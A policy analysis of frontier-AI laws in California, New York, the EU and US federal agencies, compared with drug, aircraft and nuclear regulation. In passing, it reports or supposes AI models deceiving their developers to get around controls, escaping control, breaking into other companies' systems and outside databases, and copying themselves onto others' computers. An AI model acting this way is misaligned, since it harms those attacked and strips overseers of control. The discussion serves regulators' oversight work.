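SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

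The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition would therefore probably exclude a cyberattack that caused more than $1 billion in damage if a hacker directed the model at every step.

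The definition also settles part of the argument over marginal risk. A developer may disregard the danger from information only if people can already find it in much the same form outside general-purpose AI models. The developer cannot excuse its own model's advice on growing a pathogen because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

A large developer has four main duties, each with its own trigger:

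1. As long as it qualifies as large, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
2. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. An ordinary system card can serve for this.
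3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
4. When it discovers a "critical safety incident", it must tell the office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

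The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody is hurt. Entering another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in the attack on Hugging Face, would not be enough by itself. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the developer would have to report such an attack only if the model had used deception to get around the developer's own controls and this showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

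The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a developer makes them reasonably and in good faith. It would be hard to make a case against Anthropic for saying that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress, because that was the company's best estimate.

Staff who manage these risks may report dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities without retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. This gives a board information that the chief executive's summary might omit.

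### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill legislators passed in June would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, has no such ban, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks California's law.

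The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it will not be able to postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding. OpenAI, by contrast, could choose when to confirm that Astra was Critical.

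New York is also setting up a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must pay a share of the office's costs and file a statement with it every two years, naming their owners and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer would hardly notice. The office can also add reporting requirements without a new law, which may matter more because the legislature would be too slow to keep up with the models. The act has no equivalent of California's new whistleblower protections.

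### The European Union

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the AI Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which lets it cover capable models below the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

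The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to do four things:

1. Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to break its safeguards.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use.
3. Report serious incidents "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers.

These rules require companies to reduce risk as well as disclose it. California requires a company to describe how it applies safeguards and then follow that description, but the EU requires it to mitigate the risk regardless of its own policy.

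Because the article is so short, most companies rely on a longer code of practice to show that they comply. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still convince the Commission that it complies in some other way, at least until Europe adopts a formal technical standard.

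Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order safeguards and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they fail. Starting with discussions makes sense for an office that depends on engineers explaining their systems candidly. With this approach, a long silence from the Commission could mean either that companies are complying or that it has been slow to act.

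Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, or for refusing access to a model. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the US government shut down Fable.

European fines are also much larger than California's. A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns about $2.3 million an hour, so California's largest fine for one violation would cost it less than half an hour's revenue. The largest European fine would be $600 million. In the earlier example of two competing companies, releasing early was worth $2 billion to each, so even the European fine would be enough to make a company wait only if its annual revenue exceeded about $67 billion.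 An order to withdraw the model could cost a company far more than the fine.

### Federal agencies and their waivers

Federal agencies that use AI have to follow a more detailed procedure than the American companies that build it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set out this procedure in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo covers an agency's own AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives a benefit. It does not cover national security systems or how agencies regulate companies, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk practices.

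The trigger is "high-impact" use, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, among other things. The agency must then do seven things:

1. Test the system before using it.
2. Write an impact assessment.
3. Monitor its performance.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight.
6. Offer human review and appeals where appropriate.
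7. Take feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment comes closer to weighing costs and benefits than anything the state laws require. It must state the AI's expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, its costs, and the possible effects of using it and of not using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk, so it is clear who made the decision. The memo does not specify how much benefit justifies a given level of risk.

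An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. OMB allows this if the officer finds, in writing and on the basis of a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would do one of two things:

1. Increase the overall risk to safety or rights, as it might if a hospital alarm had to wait for a second person's approval.
2. Create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

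The chief AI officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days but does not need its approval. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid and publish a summary where the law allows. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time but cannot delegate the decision to somebody more junior. Because the officer must also promote AI in the agency, they have a reason to want the project to go ahead. A chief executive who both sells a model and accepts its risks faces a stronger version of this conflict. Some agencies have limited the waiver power themselves. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

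Small pilots are exempt as well. The chief AI officer has to certify and track each one. The agency should let people opt out where possible and still follow the practices where practicable.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the system. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and could name only one waiver in use. The Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

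Reclassifying a system seems to have been easier than obtaining a waiver. The Energy Department moved two systems at another laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot, out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since software that drafts emails or files records rarely determines anyone's rights. But reclassification exempts a system from all seven practices at once and, unlike a waiver, does not have to be renewed every year.

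The deadline did change some behaviour. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, though its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Commerce were among those that had not posted an update. Agencies had plenty of notice, since they had been working on similar rules from the Biden administration since March 2024.

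### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

| Rule | What the text fixes | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The size of model, company and harm it covers, and reporting deadlines | The developer chooses its thresholds, its safeguards and how much risk to accept |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | The developer makes the same choices, and the state office may require more reporting |
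| EU AI Act and code | The duty to test and mitigate, and the maximum fine | The developer judges first what is acceptable, and the Commission can disagree |
| M-25-21 | Seven practices, a deadline and the duty to stop | Agency officials decide what is high-impact, whether to accept the risk and whether to grant a waiver |

None of these rules sets a maximum probability of disaster. SB 53 sets a threshold for the size of a harm, but not for how likely that harm may be before a company must hold its model back. Suppose one developer's framework permits a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100, and another's permits 1 in 10,000. If the first releases a model with a risk of 1 in 200 and the second releases one with a risk of 1 in 5,000, only the second has broken its framework and therefore the law, even though its model is 25 times safer.

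A developer that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to make few promises, or vague ones. Public criticism and New York's requirement to describe the procedures "in detail" discourage this. But a company can also weaken its framework later. If it dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, SB 53 would require it only to publish the new text and a justification.

Two early assessments find California's approach limited. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the choice of disclosure over restrictions on capability as deliberate, because disclosure can supply the information that later policy will need. This is a fair defence of a first law,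 but it is less reassuring about models that companies release before a second law passes.

The European code goes further because its signatories must ensure that systemic risks are "acceptable", in the European Commission's words. Signatories still define "acceptable" in their own frameworks. METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the code, that includes a step for deciding whether to accept the risk and leaves some sections blank for the company to fill in. But the Commission can order further safeguards if it finds that the company has accepted too much risk.

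The code's signatories also accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with simpler ones (European Commission, *Safety and Security Chapter*, 2025). The company must therefore show that a simpler method is enough, and the standard rises as methods improve. This requirement works less well where even the best method is inadequate, as the UK AI Security Institute fears may be the case for much more capable systems.

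In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with both SB 53 and the European code. It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four dangers that the Commission lists alongside threats to fundamental rights. OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not track manipulation as a separate category, so European rules probably led the company to address it in the new document.

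The new document applies only "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond the law. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. If OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the company could argue that breaking the promise does not violate SB 53. It would still have to avoid misleading the public about what it had done. A company may understandably keep its legal commitments modest so that it can set more ambitious goals without risking a fine, but outsiders need to know which promises are enforceable.

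### The first year in California

The dangers SB 53 describes became less hypothetical in the year after it passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study defends the law's basic arrangement, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. It also credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

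The study covers what California still has to build more than any reduction in risk. The state has yet to settle basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the state strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The second recommendation corresponds to the gap in the law's definition of an incident.

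Some of the study's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in its findings. One author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They had finished their work on the study before they moved. The moves are not surprising, because few people understand these rules.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incident reports California has received. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary until 2027. The office must anonymize and combine the figures in that summary. Because there are only a few large developers, a summary that hides which company had an accident may reveal little about what happened.

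To check companies' claims, the state will need expert staff as well as a place to send reports. SB 53 does not give the state a right to test models, so its staff must judge a developer's evidence mostly from documents the developer wrote. That requires engineers who can tell whether a test supports its conclusion, and security specialists who can recognize within hours that a routine-looking report describes a dangerous attack. The attorney general also needs lawyers who can prove what happened inside a company. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which should help those lawyers.

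New York can charge developers for the staff it needs. The EU's AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office has also opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These bring in evidence that a company might not volunteer, but reviewing it takes staff.

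Neither state's law estimates the cost of compliance. The paperwork probably costs the largest developers little, since they were already publishing frameworks and system cards before the laws required them. New York's charges should provide one of the first hard numbers. As a hypothetical example, if its office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. That would exclude the larger expense of any testing or delay a company would not otherwise have chosen.

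### Washington and the states

President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". He wanted to avoid "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The dispute is over preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself. Congress would have to pass a law that displaces SB 53, or the administration would have to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

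The administration's concern about duplication is reasonable. A developer releases the same model everywhere, so fifty different deadlines and definitions would add work without necessarily adding safety, and the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the others. But New York copied most of California's text, which weakens this argument because a company can now use largely the same documents in both states. The case for overriding these laws also depends on what would replace them. The federal process for testing new models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, covers only hacking and remains secret.

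California and New York each let their regulator accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still require a copy of each report. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exemption could become substantial if agencies buy and test more models under contracts with strict secrecy terms.

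Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that a federal rule requiring developers to obtain approval before a release would need new legislation. American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major importance, so an agency could not claim this power on its own. The researchers think such a rule would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but they worry that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow for AI. Even with authority from Congress, an agency could therefore end up enforcing outdated thresholds.

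Legislators introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). In August, Lieu, a California Democrat, was urging Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

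Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in one evening in June, so at least some developers can already do much of what the bill would require. An agent that had copied itself to someone else's computers, or a model whose weights people had downloaded, would be harder to stop. A duty to keep a working off switch would help in an emergency, but someone would still have to decide when the danger was serious enough to use it.

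## What drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators show

In the United States, selling a new medicine, carrying passengers in a new type of airliner or running a nuclear power plant requires approval from a federal agency. These agencies have made such decisions for decades, so researchers can study what happened when one hired more reviewers, left work to the manufacturer or rewrote its rules, whereas AI has no comparable record yet.

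### Paying for faster drug reviews

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the FDA could spend the fees only on drug reviews, and the fees had to add to its existing spending on reviews. Without the second condition, Congress could have cut the agency's ordinary budget by the amount of the fees, leaving the agency with no more money than before.

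In return, the companies got deadlines, set out in letters separate from the law. The FDA promised to act on nine out of ten applications within six months for "priority" drugs, which improve on existing treatments, and within 12 months, later cut to ten, for the rest. The FDA can meet a deadline by turning an application down. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives preliminary first-round approval rates of 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones. If the reviewers miss a deadline, the drug stays off the market until they finish.

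The FDA hired nearly 600 reviewers to meet its first goals under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. An FDA white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, shows that the review staff grew from the equivalent of 1,277 full-time employees in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. Approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the decline between 1991 and 2002 to the law, with most of the effect in its first five years.

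The staff and the deadlines arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The 2012 study's results suggest that capacity mattered apart from the deadlines. Its statistical models of 1,034 drug approvals include the number of staff at the FDA's drug centre, and each extra employee was associated with a monthly approval rate about 0.1% higher. For 600 employees, that compounds to roughly 80%, although the published figure is rounded so heavily that the unrounded one could give anything from 35% to 145%.

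Philipson and Sun put the benefit of the faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the cost in reduced drug safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the smallest benefit exceeds the largest cost, but only by $1.4 billion. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, made the same comparison in years of life. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of about 56,000 at most. They based the second figure on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, so it leaves out people harmed by drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning. The law probably did more good than harm, but how much more is very uncertain.

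### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that suggested the deadlines were making drug approvals less safe. They compared later safety problems in drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with those in drugs it had approved at other times. The 2012 study repeated the comparison over a longer period, using 337 drugs for the safety results. The table gives the odds of each problem for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to drugs approved at other times.

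| Later problem | 2008 study (95% confidence interval) | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5, not significant |

If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, odds 6.9 times as high would mean that about 12% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence intervals in the 2008 study are very wide because withdrawals are rare.

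The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals is much stronger. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. This peak did not exist before 1992, and it moved when the standard deadline changed from 12 months to ten.

Carpenter and colleagues attribute the rush to how differently the two kinds of failure affect the agency. A missed deadline is obvious at once and could have put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, while a poor decision may take years to become apparent. Their data on advisory committees suggest that reviewers skimp on the last stage, when they settle the warning label and the plan for managing a drug's risks.

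FDA officials disputed the 2008 study. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, then criticized the 2012 follow-up, saying that it contained clear errors in the data and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. One possible alternative explanation is that drugs with worrying side effects take longer to review, so reviewers are more likely to finish them near the deadline even if nobody rushes. The 2012 study tried to address this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with similar ones approved at the same point in the review before 1992, and still found more problems among the drugs approved just before a deadline. Nardinelli had also helped write the FDA officials' reply to the 2008 study, so he was not neutral, but that doesn't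 affect whether the data contained errors.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even where no formal target explains it. The drugs approved in these surges have more serious side effects, including more deaths. There is no medical reason for a drug to be riskier because its review ended in December, so rushing is a more likely explanation. This suggests that regulators would still rush without written deadlines, because they set themselves informal ones.

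The effect of the FDA's review deadlines on safety remains unproven, but the agency has made them more flexible. It began to follow them less strictly in 2008, and a company that submits a major amendment during the review can now extend the deadline by three months. For 2028 to 2032, the FDA proposes a further one-time extension of three months to resolve problems found in a factory inspection, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

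Reviews can be faster without being worse if agency staff get involved earlier. Under the FDA's breakthrough therapy programme, companies developing promising drugs get more feedback from the agency during development. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) finds that the programme shortened clinical development by 23% with no effect on the drugs' later safety. Inexperienced companies gained the most, and trial designs became simpler. This is probably the best evidence in the drug literature that agency capacity can ease the conflict between safety and speed, since the agency saved time by giving better advice.

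### What an AI regulator could copy from the FDA

Expert review costs much less than delay. The FDA spends an average of 7,849 staff hours on an application for a new kind of drug, or nearly four years of one person's work. At the agency's average cost per employee, that comes to about $890,000. The US AI testing centre's reported budget of $10 million would pay for 11 such reviews a year. In the earlier invented example, delay cost the company $300 million. If that delay lasted two months, the company would lose the price of a drug review in a little over four hours. A developer should therefore be willing to pay a fee if it shortens the wait by even a day.

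The fees also give the industry influence over its regulator. They covered about half of drug review costs at the time of the white paper, and $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion in fiscal 2025. Congress has to renew them every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its goals with the companies. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in the current round, industry representatives asked why the agency had spent more of the fees on payroll in a year when it cut staff. The question was fair, but a regulator that has to answer it may hesitate to annoy the companies. AI developers would have even more influence, because there are so few of them that one company's fee could pay for a large part of the regulator's staff.

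Even a steady income does not guarantee that a regulator can hire enough staff. The FDA made 100 hires towards its agreed target in fiscal 2024 but only 24 in 2025, and vacancies rose from 38 to 58. It was still meeting eight of its ten review goals at the end of the year. That is reassuring about speed, but the goals do not measure the quality of the reviews.

A deadline for AI tests would also need a rule for what happens when time runs out. The 30-day review in the June executive order has no such rule. If the developer may then release its model, officials who find something odd on day 28 have two days to prove it matters, whereas an FDA reviewer can miss a deadline and keep working.

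Congress was slow to let the FDA spend user fees on monitoring drugs after approval. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*, the agency first spent fees this way in fiscal year 2003, on drugs up to three years after approval. It could not use them throughout a drug's life until 2008. An AI testing body would need money to monitor models after release from the start, because users keep finding abilities that testers missed.

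The comparison with AI is weakest on evidence. Before a large trial of a heart drug, the company and the FDA can agree to measure the result by counting heart attacks. Nobody has agreed on a similar measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so extra AI reviewers would spend much of their time arguing about what to test. A drug's molecule also stays the same from year to year, and the company must apply to make an important change to how it manufactures the drug, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model or give it new tools within weeks.

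### Boeing and the delegated inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the law lets it delegate much of the work. Under a system it adopted in 2005, a manufacturer's own employees approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work while the company developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The system has advantages, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and American air travel became very safe under it.

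The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command, based on a single sensor. Bad readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Several official inquiries followed. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. A panel of aviation authorities from the United States and nine other jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Late in development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move the tail's stabiliser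 at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA officials did not know.

Aviation already had strict numerical limits on risk, such as the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures. They did not help with the 737 MAX because the limit for a system depends on how bad its failure would be, and Boeing made that judgement. It rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, showed that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

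The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for instance over how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive an engine breaking apart. More expertise would have made no difference in those cases, because the FAA already had people who understood the problem.

After the first MAX crash, the FAA faced a decision much like those about AI models. Its staff estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months later. The FAA decided badly despite having the estimate it needed, which was a good one by the standards of AI risk because it drew on a real accident and a known fleet.

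### After the crashes

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months and took back the job of inspecting each new plane before delivery. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA cannot delegate certain critical work on a novel design until its own staff have checked the underlying assumptions.

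These changes were sensible, but Boeing's problems continued. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The next month, an expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work could still face retaliation for raising concerns. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The agency argued that this would let its staff spend more time watching the production line. It may be right, since it is better to catch missing bolts during production than at the final inspection.

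AI companies mostly test their own models, so their evaluators are in much the same position as Boeing's delegated engineers. A government that relies on them should decide for itself how serious a failure would be, because everything else depends on that judgement. It should also ask companies to report late changes. Boeing presented MCAS as a small extension of an existing system, and AI developers can just as easily present a large gain in ability as a minor update.

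Even when its oversight is lax, the FAA can refuse to issue the certificate an airliner needs, a power that the American and British AI testing institutes lack over AI models. The FAA also had about five years between Boeing's application and the MAX's approval. An AI developer may release several models in a year, so a regulator that waited for a full set of documents would still be reading them when the next model came out.

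Aircraft are also easier to withdraw from use than some AI models. In March 2019, aviation authorities could ground nearly 400 MAX aircraft within days because airlines knew where each one was. A government could likewise withdraw a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not one that people have downloaded.

### Reactor rules, from tape measures to risk models

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried both detailed design rules and performance-based ones, sometimes for the same hazard. In 1975, a worker's candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and knocked out several safety systems. The NRC responded with rules on how to protect the cables of backup systems. Among other options, a plant could separate the cables with a barrier that would withstand a fire for three hours, or keep them 20 feet apart and install detectors and automatic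 fire suppression. An inspector could check much of this with a tape measure. But many older plants had no room for the separation and had to ask for exemptions, even where a fire was unlikely to spread.

Since 2004, plants have been able to choose a performance-based standard instead. The operator models how fires would start and spread, calculates the risk of damage to the reactor, and spends money where it would lower that risk most. This makes better use of the money, but the first two plants to switch did not get approval until 2010. The operators had to build the models, and the NRC needed people who could judge whether the models were reliable. A regulator therefore needs more expertise to apply performance-based rules than detailed ones.

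Detailed rules cause more trouble when the design is new. The NRC wrote most of its requirements for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. NuScale, an American company, applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor that was also water-cooled, and the NRC's technical review took until August 2020. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million on the design and the application. Reactors cooled by liquid sodium or molten salt fit these requirements even less well, and their developers may need an exemption from each requirement that makes no sense for their design.

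In January 2019, Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write a set of rules for any kind of reactor. Under the resulting rules, called Part 53, an applicant has to show that the plant meets stated safety goals, such as a limit on the radiation dose at the edge of the site after an accident, but has more freedom in how to meet them. An early staff draft ran to about 1,200 pages, and developers complained that it was more burdensome than the rules it was supposed to improve on. The commissioners ordered a simpler version in March 2024 and published it as a proposal that October. The NRC issued the final rule in the spring of 2026, so nobody has yet built a reactor under it.

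The old rules also allowed faster decisions than their critics expected. In December 2025, the NRC used them to finish its safety evaluation for the construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application. The NRC had talked with the company for years beforehand, and the FDA similarly found with breakthrough drugs that early contact saved time later. But the NRC was also under heavy political pressure. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the speed came from better preparation and how much from fear of missing the deadline.

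AI rules based on training compute resemble the 20-foot rule because they are easy to check but become less useful as designs change. A risk threshold for AI would be closer to a performance-based rule. Such rules work for reactors because engineers have spent decades measuring how fuel melts and how radiation spreads, and can compare their predictions with experiments. AI developers have no such experiments for checking their estimates of the chance that a model escapes control.

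The NRC's pace would also be far too slow for AI. When Congress ordered the new rules, OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page. Seven years is tolerable for reactors because they run for 40 years or more and change little in that time.

One nuclear practice would transfer fairly easily. The NRC stations its own inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant, where they can observe work without notice and talk to the staff. The closest equivalent in AI is METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which needed the company's consent. Permanent inspectors at an AI company could see a model during training, before anyone has written a favorable summary of it. They could only observe what happens on the company's own computers, though, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards through further training.

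## The case for and against more codified decisions

Officials do most of the work on a detailed rule, such as the nuclear regulator's 20-foot distance, when they write it, whereas they do most of the work on a performance-based rule each time they apply it. The legal economist Louis Kaplow worked out when each approach is cheaper in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which calls a law a rule if officials settle its content before people act and a standard if they settle it afterwards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, gives a 70-mile-an-hour speed limit as an example of a rule and a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" as an example of a standard, which it calls a principle.

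### When a rule repays its cost

A rule costs more to write because officials have to investigate the problem in advance. It costs less to apply, so it pays when similar cases keep coming up. Suppose that writing the rule costs $R$ more than writing the standard, that it saves $s$ on each decision, and that officials make $n$ decisions a year. If the rule stays useful for $T$ years, it is worth writing when

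$$n \times T > \frac{R}{s}.$$

In an invented example, a rule on frontier models might cost an extra $10 million to write and save $600,000 per decision, about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on reviewing a new drug. The rule would recover its extra cost after 17 decisions. If six developers each released four models a year, with one decision per model, that would take eight and a half months.

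The rule may not last that long. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in a June 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that a safety standard issued then might well be irrelevant by September. A rule that lasted three months would cover only six decisions. But revising a rule should cost less than writing a new one. If each revision cost $3 million, five decisions would be enough to pay for it. On these figures, frontier decisions are frequent enough to justify rules only if each revision keeps much of the old text.

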